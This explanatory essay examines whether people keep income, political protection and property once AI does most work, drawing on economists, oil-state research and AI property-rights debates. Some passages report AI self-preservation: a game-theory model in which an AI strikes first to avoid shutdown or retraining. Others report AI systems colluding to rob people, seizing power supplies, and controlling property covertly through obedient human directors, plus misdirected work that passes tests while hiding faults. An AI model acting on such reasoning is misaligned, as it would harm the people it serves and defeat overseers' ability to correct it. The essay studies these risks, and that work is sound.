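| | Few agents | Many agents, partly aligned | Many agents, badly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent labour | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alignment | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Verifiable share | 60% | 20% | 10% |
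| Measured output | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Leak | 10 | 400 | 810 |
| Depreciation | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Left for people to consume or invest | 150 | 400 | −10 |

In the middle column, the leak has grown 40-fold and output only fivefold, yet people have more than twice as much left as before. Human consumption can keep rising as long as each increase in output is larger than the increases in the leak and depreciation combined. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns of collapse if the leak grows faster than productivity. That is correct in the long run, because a leak that always grows faster than output must eventually overtake it, but people could be better off for many years before then.

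In the right-hand column, people can consume only by letting the capital stock run down. An owner who read the accounts might not notice, because measured output is 1,000 in both columns with many agents. Misdirected work passes the available tests at first. The paper's examples are software that works but contains a hidden weakness, and an investment fund whose steady profits conceal the risk of a rare, enormous loss. Using AI to check AI may not solve this, because systems with similar training tend to miss the same faults.

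The model includes no measurements of alignment or of the verifiable share, so it cannot be used to determine which column an actual economy is in. Firms also have some reason to stop the leak, because they bear part of the loss. They have less reason to care about losses that fall on customers or the public, or that appear only years later.

### A human economy beside an AI economy

In Growiec and colleagues' dual economy, by contrast, AI systems openly own capital. Managers might let the systems control their own earnings to win market share, or the systems might take that control themselves. The human part of the economy falls behind because it still relies on human thinking, which the AI part no longer needs.

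Suppose the human economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% annually, while the AI economy produces 1 unit and grows by 30%. The two are the same size after 19 years. After 38 years, the human economy produces about 212 units and the AI economy about 21,000. The human economy has more than doubled, but its share of total output has fallen to 1%.

The gap need not open this quickly if people can invest in the AI economy. If they could buy shares in it on the same terms as AI systems, their capital would earn the same return, and their share would shrink only through leaks or because they spent more of their income than AI systems did. Alexander's frozen distribution would then apply to both people and AI systems. But AI-owned firms that could pay for their own growth would have little reason to sell shares to anyone.

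People's consumption can rise in the dual economy if their own production keeps growing, AI systems respect their property, and the two economies don't compete too hard for the same resources. Growiec and colleagues expect competition to be a problem on a finite planet, where both economies would need energy, land and minerals. A conflict over these could lead AI systems to disregard human property altogether. An AI economy would avoid much of this competition once it operated in space.

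### When a smaller share becomes a loss

Someone could reasonably accept a tiny share of an enormous total. Zvi would happily take a thousand times what he has now, plus freedom from ageing, even if others owned galaxies. But he worries that great wealth turns into political power, and that AI systems might agree among themselves to take what people own. Even if neither happens, people are worse off if their share shrinks so much that they can buy less than before.

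If people lose 1% of their holdings each round, total capital has to grow by slightly more than 1% per round for their holdings to grow. At 10% growth, they gain almost 9% a round. If growth stopped because energy or land had run out, the same 1% loss would make them poorer.

Rising prices can push people over the threshold even while their incomes grow. Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 40 on food, housing and energy and 60 on everything else. Its income then doubles, while AI systems bid up the price of land and power. If other prices stay the same, the household can afford everything it used to buy until the price of necessities reaches 3.5 times its old level. Above five times, it can't afford the necessities even if it buys nothing else. Owning land or a power station would protect it, but owning shares in a company that has to buy land and power might not.

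A household that lives on its capital can also lose it at an accelerating rate once its living costs exceed its returns. Suppose it owns 250 of capital, earns 20% a year, or 50, and spends 40, so its wealth grows. If its living costs rise to 60, it has to sell 10 of its capital in the first year. The smaller holding earns less, so it has to sell 12 in the second year and still more in the third. Within ten years it has nothing left. Trammell and Patel argue that in a fully automated economy neither a family that has spent its capital nor its heirs could ever earn it back, because their work would no longer pay enough.

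## Judging whether governments would keep protecting and paying people

Most people with neither wages nor capital would have to rely on the state for support. Owners of capital would need the state too, because shares are worth little unless courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Both groups would depend on governments that no longer needed their work.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), expect most governments to lose interest in people whose work is no longer needed. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can affect who stays in power, by voting or threatening revolt. A government that builds good schools today gets citizens who earn more and pay more tax, some of whom it needs as soldiers and officials. If machines did all this work, money spent on schools would earn the government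 nothing. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but nobody in power would have a financial reason to pay for them. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

In an earlier essay, *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition*, Laine gives three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: Enlightenment ideas put more weight on the individual, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and states gained from having free, educated and prosperous citizens. AI would make help more affordable, and Laine thinks its effect on people's ideals would be complicated. Only the third reason would disappear, so the argument depends on how much of the improvement came from states' self-interest.

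Drago and Laine use history to argue that self-interest matters a great deal. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held most of the power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, so power spread more widely. They grant that cultures and institutions have a lot of inertia, but they expect competition between states to wear it down. A country that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might fall behind one that didn't.

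### What happened in oil states

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil or minerals are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they collect rents from a resource and depend less on taxing their citizens' work. The "resource curse" is the claim that such wealth tends to harm a country's economy, society or politics.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much these states can differ. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, report that both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and that each had a single autocratic ruler throughout. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the oil money. *Position* (2026),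 which argues for a tax on AI use, lists Oman among the countries where oil has left most citizens in abject poverty, but the fall in child deaths there is evidence against this.

Eibl and Hertog think fear leads some rulers to share oil money they would rather keep. When an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government, these rulers improve schools and clinics to win away its supporters. Separatist movements don't have this effect, since rulers usually send soldiers against them. In a global comparison, oil states that faced a threat to the central government had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that faced none. The results for primary schools were mixed, and similar threats had no clear benefit in countries without oil, where governments had less money to spend.

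This is not very reassuring, because AI could remove rulers' fear of being overthrown. Drago and Laine expect governments with AI surveillance and autonomous drones to detect nearly all serious threats and defeat any uprising. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents a cause to rally around, but that reason only matters to a ruler who worries about opponents.

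The evidence is strongest for a narrower claim, that oil helps autocracies survive. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) cites a review of 246 estimates from 29 studies that found oil has a robust negative effect on democracy. It adds that no country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. One common explanation is that oil money lets governments cut taxes and buy off their critics. People who pay tax may also watch officials more closely. In a field experiment in Indonesia's Blora district, a taxation treatment led people to monitor officials more, while a windfall income treatment did not.

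Some researchers dispute even the link with autocracy. When Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, the link disappeared or reversed. Andersen and Ross replied that it appeared only after the 1970s, when many developing countries nationalised their oil industries and began to collect rents that had previously gone to foreign companies. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner argue that researchers have mistaken particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a global pattern.

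A further problem is that many studies of health and schooling compare an oil state with a country that reached the same income without oil, and the second country will often have better hospitals and schools. Eibl and Hertog point out that a fairer comparison would be with the same oil state if it had never found oil, which would probably be poorer. A few studies that avoid this bias find that resources improve people's lives on average.

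If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. A government that owned its AI companies, or took most of their profits in tax, would be more like an oil state than one that left those profits in private hands would be. The revenue that could pay for everyone's support would also make the government less dependent on its people.

### Why Norway is different

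Existing democracies seem to be much less vulnerable. Wiens, Poast and Clark, in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic. They note that the theory does not necessarily imply that existing democracies are in danger. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, others find no such effect, and others find that it harms poorer ones. There are too few oil-rich democracies to settle the matter. Elections don't guarantee that the money reaches people. In Brazilian towns, higher oil revenue raised spending on public services, but much of the money went missing.

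Norway is the best-known success. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns of political trouble if workers own little capital, but gives Norway as a counterexample because its oil fund plausibly benefits most citizens. Drago and Laine put the fund at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person. They also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden on why other countries may struggle to copy Norway. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, working courts and a press that monitored the government.

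Poorer oil producers mostly lacked these institutions when the money arrived. In a model described by Princeton University, a region's starting point largely decides whether it ends up with a diverse economy and strong institutions or with neither. An outside shock can also make a diverse economy dependent on its resource, which is hard to reverse. If the model applies to AI, a country with good institutions today has a better chance of sharing the income from it, but could still fail to do so.

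Norway also still needs its people. Oil provides only about 30% of government revenue, and Norwegians staff the hospitals, ministries and army. Even the Gulf monarchies need workers to pump the oil, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will eventually run out. A government funded by AI would have neither reason to look after people. Oil states show that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but all of them have still needed human work.

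### Borretti's argument that owners and officials would follow

Drago and Laine worry mostly about people without power. Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* (2026), argues that the powerful would lose out too. He assumes that machines can do all work at least as well as people and more cheaply. He pictures a pyramid with the machines at the bottom, the state at the top and a thin layer of rich owners between them. Most other people live on welfare, which the state pays for by taxing the machine economy. He then expects three things to happen:

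1. Owners become useless to the state. The old aristocracy supplied army officers, but machines can now fight wars and plan them. They also run the owners' companies, so an owner who is still chief executive has a purely ceremonial job.
2. The state takes the owners' assets, most likely in a war, when owners might object to giving up their planes and factories. Today a government that seizes companies damages its own economy, because people work less hard if they expect to lose what they earn. AI systems would carry on as before, under a board of generals and politicians.
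3. Competition removes people from the state itself. Human leaders need sleep, know less than the machines and take longer to decide, so the states that leave most decisions to AI win. The remaining human leaders choose from options that AI systems have prepared, and the systems know in advance what they will choose.

Borretti expects most critics to object that the rich already control the state. He replies that the rich have much less political power than people suppose. That is debatable, but the second step of his argument has a more serious weakness, because it assumes that AI systems obey whoever the state says owns them. If a company has built its systems to take orders only from its own managers, the owners can refuse to hand over control and can bargain with the government. Borretti later doubts that a superhuman machine would be content to serve people like a butler. If he is right,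 the state could not count on the machines to accept its seizure of the companies.

If the machines do reliably obey the state, the second step could help ordinary people. A government that could seize AI companies without reducing output could also tax them heavily without reducing it, as long as the machines kept investing no matter who received the profits. Voters in a working democracy could use that power to pay themselves, but the danger would then come from whoever controlled the state.

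The third step is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A country under missile attack may have to respond faster than its leaders can, but a government has time to decide the level of pensions. It could hand urgent decisions to machines and keep the slower ones for itself. It might still lose effective control of those if ministers depended on AI for every figure they saw, like the owner in Aghion and Tirole's model who understands only one decision in twenty. That loss of control would probably be slower than in Borretti's wartime example and could go unnoticed for longer.

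### Why the payments might continue

Governments already support many people whose work they do not need. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) points out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. A government that valued people only for their output would have little reason to make these transfers or pay for nursing homes.

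In their account, taxpayers sustain these transfers by enforcing them on each other. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund a legal system that makes him pay. The others keep contributing because they would be forced to pay too if they stopped. The transfers can therefore continue even if no individual taxpayer wants to pay for them.

Owners could go on paying tax for generations and then stop quite suddenly, because widespread payment and widespread evasion can each last once established. Suppose a thousand owners each owe 10 a year in tax. The courts catch half of those who evade it and take 30 from each, so evasion costs 15 on average and everybody pays. Then suppose many owners stop paying at once, and the courts lose so much funding that they can catch only one evader in five. Evasion now costs 6 on average, so the remaining owners have a reason to stop as well.

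Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could end the payments. They compare the arrangement to one in which robot owners cooperate only with other owners who give money to the rest of the population. Such giving could continue forever by the same logic, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

Pensioners also have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. Most workers expect to grow old, many have elderly parents, and most pensioners paid taxes for decades. Governments still need the workers who support pensions. A small group of owners paying for everyone else might feel much less connected to the people they supported. However, people without work would be the great majority of voters.

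Those votes are central to the view that law and democracy do more than serve whoever owns the capital. A person's vote counts the same whether she earns a salary or lives on benefits. Politicians have to win elections, judges spend their careers applying rules they did not write, and many people sincerely believe everyone has rights. All of these could still protect people after their work lost its value. In Norway, voters and officials who were used to sharing power decided to share the country's oil money too.

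Drago and Laine accept part of this. They list voting among the reasons the powerful care about people, and they think a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the curse. But they doubt democracy would survive for long once it stopped making a country stronger. They point to the historian Ian Morris, who argues that almost all farming societies became hierarchical, and that industrial states later needed educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. If Morris is right, today's values may owe more to industry than people like to think. However, values can outlive the conditions that produced them, and nobody knows for how long.

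Trammell and Ho raise a similar worry about power. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because cities and literacy made it easier for workers to organise and strike. People without work could still vote, but they could not strike if a government ignored the result. Elections would then bind the government only if those who ran the police and army insisted. If machines replaced human soldiers and officials, much would depend on whether the machines would refuse an illegal order and who could change their instructions.

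*Position* recommends taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. Acting early makes sense because people still have leverage, but a later parliament could repeal the tax. Repeal would be harder if millions of people already received regular payments from the tax and could organise to defend them, as Eibl and Hertog expect of welfare programmes.

### What it would cost to pay everyone

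Supporting people would become much more affordable if output grew. Paying each of 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, $20,000 a year would cost $6.6 trillion annually. That is 22% of a $30 trillion economy but only 2.2% of a $300 trillion economy.

The lower figure also weakens the argument that generous countries would fall behind. Suppose two countries would each grow by 20% a year if they reinvested all their output. If one spends 2.2% of its output on its people, it grows by about 19.6%, and after twenty years its rival is only about 8% larger. If it spends 22%, it grows by 15.6%, and its rival ends up about twice as large. Generosity would therefore put a country at a competitive disadvantage mainly in the early years, before output had grown much. A country that kept the payment at $20,000 would fall behind by less than these figures suggest, because the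 payment would take a smaller share of output each year.

All of this assumes that $20,000 still buys what it buys now. Suppose a person spends $12,000 of it on food, housing and energy and $8,000 on everything else. If machines bid up the price of land and power, she will need a larger payment to buy the same things. The table shows what the government would have to pay if other prices stay the same.

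| | Today | Output ten times larger, same prices | Output ten times larger, necessities cost 10 times as much | Output ten times larger, necessities cost 25 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $30 trillion | $300 trillion | $300 trillion | $300 trillion |
| Payment needed per person | $20,000 | $20,000 | $128,000 | $308,000 |
| Total cost | $6.6 trillion | $6.6 trillion | $42 trillion | $102 trillion |
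| Share of output | 22% | 2.2% | 14% | 34% |

If necessities rise in price as fast as the economy grows, their cost stays at about 13% of output however rich the country becomes. If they rise faster, supporting people can become harder as output grows. In the last column, it takes a larger share of output than today. If the government still paid $20,000 when necessities cost ten times as much, recipients could buy only a sixth of the food, housing and energy they had before.

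Higher rents and power bills would be income for landlords and energy companies, and Drago and Laine expect both to earn more than ever. A government could tax that income to help people keep up with rising prices. But keeping a hectare of farmland for people would mean giving up whatever machines could have produced there, and that loss would grow as the machines improved.

The rule for adjusting the payment each year also matters. Growiec and colleagues observe that a basic income fixed in money terms soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. Linking it to average prices may not be enough. Suppose a recipient spends $12,000 of her $20,000 payment on necessities, which have a weight of 40% in the official price index. Necessities then become 50% more expensive, while the price of everything else halves. The index falls by 10%, so her payment drops to $18,000. Her necessities now cost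 $18,000, which leaves nothing for anything else, even though the payment has kept pace with official inflation. A payment linked to the price of necessities would avoid this. So would one set as a share of output, as long as the price of necessities did not rise faster than output per person.

### What failure would look like

Government revenue would probably change first. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine compare this with Saudi Arabia, where oil provides about 75% of revenue, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where mining provides about a third. They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold when a rich country's revenue starts to look like that of these two countries. But a country that successfully taxed AI companies to support its people would see the same shift. The shift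 would show that the government could ignore its citizens without losing much revenue, but it would take other evidence to find out whether it was doing so.

A loss of political rights would be a clearer warning than a loss of income, because people who become poorer can still vote in another government if elections work. Without working elections, they depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge. Signs could include a government postponing elections, restricting protest, ignoring court rulings or replacing police officers with machines that take orders only from its leaders.

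Benefits could also fall behind the price of necessities, which one could detect by comparing the payment with what recipients spend on rent, food and heating. If this happened for a single year, the government might only be short of money. If it continued for several years while government revenue was growing, the government would be choosing to let people become poorer. Voters might still reverse that choice at the next election, provided the winners could make the police, the army and the AI companies carry out the new policy.

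## Deciding whether AI systems should be allowed to own property

While governments can still enforce their decisions, they have to settle whether an AI system may own anything. At present an AI system is property, like other software, and its owner keeps whatever it earns. A legislature could leave this unchanged, or it could let AI systems hold money and assets in their own names, either without limits or with some kinds of property reserved for people. The choice affects the human share, because people don't receive what AI systems earn and keep. It also affects whether AI systems would gain or lose by robbing people.

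### What the law allows now

At least two American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, the status that would let a system own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Idaho did so in 2022, in an act that also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. In 2025 an Ohio legislator introduced a broader bill that would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors, and hold people responsible for harm their systems cause.

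Laws like these govern legal title but not effective control. A person could form a company, make herself its only director and sign a contract to follow an AI system's instructions. The company could then buy a power station at the system's direction. A trust could do much the same if the trustee held assets to run and improve a particular system. Both arrangements are vulnerable because the director or trustee could take the money and the system could not sue. That gives the system a reason to choose people it can pay, watch or threaten.

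To close this gap, a law would have to cover whoever makes decisions about the property and benefits from it, as well as whoever holds title. Enforcing it would be difficult, since a director who always follows an AI's advice because it is good looks just like one who has promised to obey the AI.

### Keeping the peace by trading

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that treating capable AI systems as property would lead to violence. They are concerned with systems that have their own goals and could either win or lose a fight with people. An owner has good reason to shut down or retrain such a system, because she would benefit more from a replacement that shares more of her goals. The system can foresee this, which gives it a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game with invented payoffs, where only the order of the numbers matters.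 In the game, people attack by shutting down, retraining or completely controlling the system, while the AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

| Without rights | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

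A right not to be deleted may not be enough. Owners could still make the system work for them but would have to leave it something. The system will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could expect from a fight, and the owners will prefer this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If there is 5,000 to divide, the system can have 1,500 and the owners 3,500, but if there is 4,000 or less, no division satisfies both. Whatever the system gets also reduces the owners' share, so it has reason to doubt that they will honour the right for long.

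Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, which companies already have. Under a contract, a system could design a vaccine in return for computing time. The system would need property rights to keep the computing time it earns, and the right to sue so that nobody could force it into a bad bargain by threatening to destroy it. In their model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

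| With rights | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0, people 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Neither side gains any longer by attacking the other, unless the other is about to attack rather than keep trading. Peace therefore requires each side to expect peace from the other. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could easily exploit them instead.

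The result depends heavily on how long trade lasts. If the players value later gains less than earlier ones, more deals can't always make up the difference, though Salib and Goldstein remark in a note that they generally can. If each deal is worth 0.06% less to a player than the one before, an endless series of deals adds up to 3 / 0.0006, or exactly 5,000, and with any steeper discount the total stays below that. At one deal a day, this means valuing gains a year away about 20% less than gains today. A 0.06% chance each day that trade will end for good has the same effect. There would still be a limit with other payoffs, though a different one.

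Trade can last only as long as people have something to sell. AI systems might buy land and hardware from people for a while, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that once people have sold these, they have only their work left to offer. For trade to continue after that, Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage. As with wages, it helps people only while AI systems are short of something that people don't need, such as chips. AI systems that are short of chips might pay people to maintain their servers. If they are short of energy instead, Salib and Goldstein expect them to seize the power supply and let people starve.

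One side stops gaining from trade when the other becomes cheaper to replace than to pay. For example, once a robot can maintain the servers for less than it costs to keep a technician alive, an AI system gains nothing by hiring her. Both sides are then back in the prisoner's dilemma, but the AI systems now have the property they accumulated over years of trading.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade prevents violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side still needed some of the other's work. Their model also covers only whether the two sides fight. People could lose nearly all their share without a fight if AI systems traded honestly but saved more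 than people did.

### Keeping the peace by precedent

Another argument for letting AI systems own property does not depend on people being useful. The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of it in a 2009 blog post, which Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes. He compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace with people through the same law they used among themselves.

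In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI systems might respect people's property if they held their own under the same rules, because any system that helped to rob people would weaken the rules that protect its own savings. He compares this with Alaska, whose property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing.

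A calculation shows how strong this deterrent would have to be. Suppose AI systems hold 95% of all wealth and people hold 5%. If the systems take everything, they run an added risk, *q*, of later losing it all because property is no longer safe. On average, they keep 1 − *q* of the total. They gain from the robbery only if that is more than 0.95, so the added risk must be below 5%. If people hold half of all wealth, the systems gain at any added risk below 50%. The last column adds the assumption that taking the property destroys a fifth of all wealth, the figure Salib and Goldstein use in an example about war.

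| Share of wealth that people hold | Robbery pays if the added risk is below | Same, if a fifth of all wealth is destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 20% | Never pays |
| 5% | 5% | Never pays |

So precedent protects people best when they own little. They could still be comfortable, since 5% of an enormous economy may be far more than they have today. But the protection is weakest at the start, when people own nearly everything and legislators have to decide whether AI systems can own property. In those years people would have to depend on their own strength, or on AI systems still needing them.

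The calculation treats AI systems as a single owner, so it may overstate how attractive robbery would be to many of them. If a few strong systems kept all the proceeds, the others would share the risk and get nothing, so they would have a reason to stop the robbery.

### What would make robbery risky

The risk is high if most AI systems could plausibly be the next to lose their property. In AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host, Daniel Filan, doubts this and suggests that AI systems could cut out everyone who produces nothing and leave useful systems alone. Assadi answers that today's useful systems will become obsolete too, and will then live on their savings, as people do. A rule that the useless lose their property would be bad for anyone who expects to be useless one day. This reply depends on AI continuing to improve in ways that leave older systems behind.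 If owners could upgrade old systems indefinitely, those systems would be at less risk of losing their property.

Filan then imagines that the best systems do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete, while weaker ones do the rest. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might respond to a robbery by refusing to work for the same wages. But the strong systems could seize the weaker ones' hardware and run copies of themselves on it. Human conquerors can't do this with the people they defeat, so conquest may be more tempting for AI. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could destroy their computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple jobs. Whether such threats would work depends on how well the strong systems could protect the hardware, and neither Filan nor Assadi claims to know that.

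A single theft could also set off others. Filan suggests that each AI system might have a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that after the first theft the rest would have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent systems, the chance that at least one takes property is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Assadi agrees this is a concern, though other systems might police the thief to protect the rules they all depend on.

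### Where the protection fails

Assadi identifies circumstances in which AI systems would have little to fear from a precedent. One is that a single system becomes so dominant that it needs nobody else. This could happen if better AI kept speeding up the research that improves AI. The usual test is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above one and gradually slows if it is below one. Assadi gives about even odds that it has been above one in recent years, but he puts the chance of runaway acceleration at only 5% to 10%, because developers could not add chips or outside data quickly enough to sustain it.

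He also expects AI to enter the economy gradually because its abilities are uneven, citing systems that could solve olympiad mathematics problems but had trouble booking a flight. Such examples quickly become outdated, and a dominant system could also emerge through ordinary business. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents produce data as they work, which can make every copy in the firm better at the job. If this keeps lowering the cost of producing more, the largest firm will tend to outgrow the rest. AI agents also avoid some of the problems that limit the size of human firms, such as slow communication and employees' reluctance to work.

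Precedent would also lose its force if AI systems could commit to robbing people but never each other. Hadfield and Koh describe one way they might do this. Two programs that can read each other's source code can each follow the rule "cooperate only if the other program is the same as this one", which makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In a more ordinary example of cooperation, independent pricing algorithms have already learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory tests and in real markets.

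Assadi doubts that AI systems could coordinate this perfectly. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even with full access, so reading another system's code may reveal little about what it will do. The parties might build a "treaty bot" together to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He also thinks that being better at coordinating need not lead to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man who sells ice cream on a beach, and it doesn't take his stall. But Amazon and the ice cream seller both answer to a government that is stronger than either. AI systems and people would not both answer to such a government if AI systems controlled the police.

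The distinction between AI systems and people could make it safe for AI systems to take people's property. An AI system may reasonably worry about a rule that takes property from obsolete workers, because it could become obsolete too. But no AI system can become human, so a rule that only humans lose their property threatens none of them. Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war, and that future alliances are more likely to include both people and AI systems. He thinks withholding rights from AI systems would make the distinction more prominent, and points out that rebelling slaves have often killed free people indiscriminately.

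Filan points out that people kill pigs without worrying that AI might one day treat people the same way. Assadi replies that pigs cannot take part in a bargain, whereas people can understand and respect property. Assadi adds that most people have never considered how more capable beings might judge them, while AI systems will know from the beginning that better ones are coming. The reply has some force, but Filan notes that most people who have thought about advanced AI for years still eat meat.

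### What the historical cases support

Assadi's most striking case is Soviet "war communism". After 1917 the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories, and in the interview he reports that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was going on at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the confiscations caused. The confiscations also threatened almost everyone who owned anything, whereas confiscation by AI systems that robbed only people would be much narrower.

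The Cherokees are a closer comparison, and a worrying one. Under President Jefferson, the United States encouraged them to take up modern farming and give up the land they would no longer need. They did, and adopted a government modelled on the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Jackson's administration broke the treaties and expelled them. Assadi considers this irrational, because other tribes then had no reason to trust American promises and the wars that followed were costly. That may be right, but the Cherokees still lost their land. The robbery also didn't spread to white Americans, whose own property remained safe enough for their economy to grow quickly.

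Assadi points out that most conquerors do not take everything. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and according to one account, the Mongols dropped a plan to turn northern China into pasture after an adviser persuaded them that taxing its farmers would pay better. But those princes and farmers had something their rulers wanted, such as local authority or grain. People who do no useful work would be more like the Tasmanians, whom British settlers almost wiped out. Assadi argues that people might still fare better than the Tasmanians, because the Tasmanians faced an enormous gap in technology from the start and had never shared a system of law with the settlers.

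Enclosure in England shows that sharing a system of law isn't always enough to protect people's property. For centuries, villagers had grazed animals and gathered fuel on common land. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned such land into private fields, because landowners could earn more from it that way. Villagers with a formal legal claim usually received a plot or some money, but many whose claim rested on custom got nothing. Landowners had no reason to fear losing their own land, since the acts strengthened their titles. If AI systems came to dominate lawmaking, they might likewise abolish the kinds of property that only people hold, one act at a time, without alarming other owners.

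A footnote in Salib and Goldstein's article gives a case that supports Assadi better. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. When it imprisoned a merchant, his creditors lost their money too, so foreign traders became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. Robbing one group can hurt others who have a financial stake in its property, so people might be safer if AI systems held their bonds, insured their houses and shared ownership of companies with them than if they lived on separate property that nobody else depended on.

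### What people would give up

In an automated economy, AI work might earn most of the income, so letting AI systems keep their wages could cost people most of what they would otherwise receive. Suppose output is 1,000, of which AI work earns 700 and land, buildings and machines earn 300. If AI systems are property and people own everything, people receive all 1,000. If AI systems keep their wages, people receive 300. If the companies that trained them take a tenth of those wages, people receive 370, and the AI systems have 630 to spend or invest.

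Filan wonders why anyone would then pay to build an AI system, and suggests that the proposal might secretly be a way to pause AI development. Assadi's main answer is that companies would train systems to hand over their wages voluntarily. Relying on those wages would give companies a stronger commercial reason to make AI share its makers' goals. The danger of an AI revolt falls on everyone, so no single company has enough reason to prevent it, but a company loses money if its systems refuse to hand over their wages.

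This answer partly weakens the case for the proposal. If a company can train a system to give away its earnings, it can probably train the system not to rob people, which makes property rights less important. Assadi accepts that property rights would be pointless if such training always worked. He recommends them because it may fail, and because the goals of later generations of AI may drift even if the first ones are reliable. He would give these rights only to systems whose goals stay consistent across situations, which he thought ruled out the models of early 2026.

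Assadi expects AI systems to end up with most property regardless of the law. He puts the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5% to 10% if governments follow his advice and perhaps twice that if they don't, though he makes clear that these are guesses. If they are roughly right, a legislature that followed his advice would give up a large part of people's income to avoid about half of the risk.

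### Reserving property for people

The case against AI ownership is simplest if the supply of land and energy sites limits all other production. In Korinek's model, people survive if AI systems own nothing, but also if people keep a permanent claim on part of the resources that are in fixed supply. A legislature could therefore let AI systems own money, machines and patents but reserve some land and energy sites for people.

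AI systems could still use the reserved sites by renting them. Suppose the rent stays at 10% of output while output rises from 1,000 to 10,000. People's annual rent then rises from 100 to 1,000. If they had sold the sites at the start for twenty years' rent, they would have received 2,000, and the next generation might get none of it. A ban on sales protects that generation, though it also stops an owner who badly needs the money from selling.

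A ban on AI systems owning land would also have to limit the length of leases and stop owners from selling their future rents, because a 999-year lease with all the rent paid on the first day is effectively a sale. It would have to cover companies too, since an AI system could otherwise buy all the shares of a company that owns land.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge would go further and prevent AI populations that can support themselves. In practice, this might mean requiring an accountable person or company to pay for each system's hardware and electricity, and barring systems from using their own earnings to run more copies. Even Salib and Goldstein, who favour AI property, oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves, since the copies could soon far outnumber people. They also oppose a right to self-improvement and a right to privacy, since privacy could hide preparations for an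 attack.

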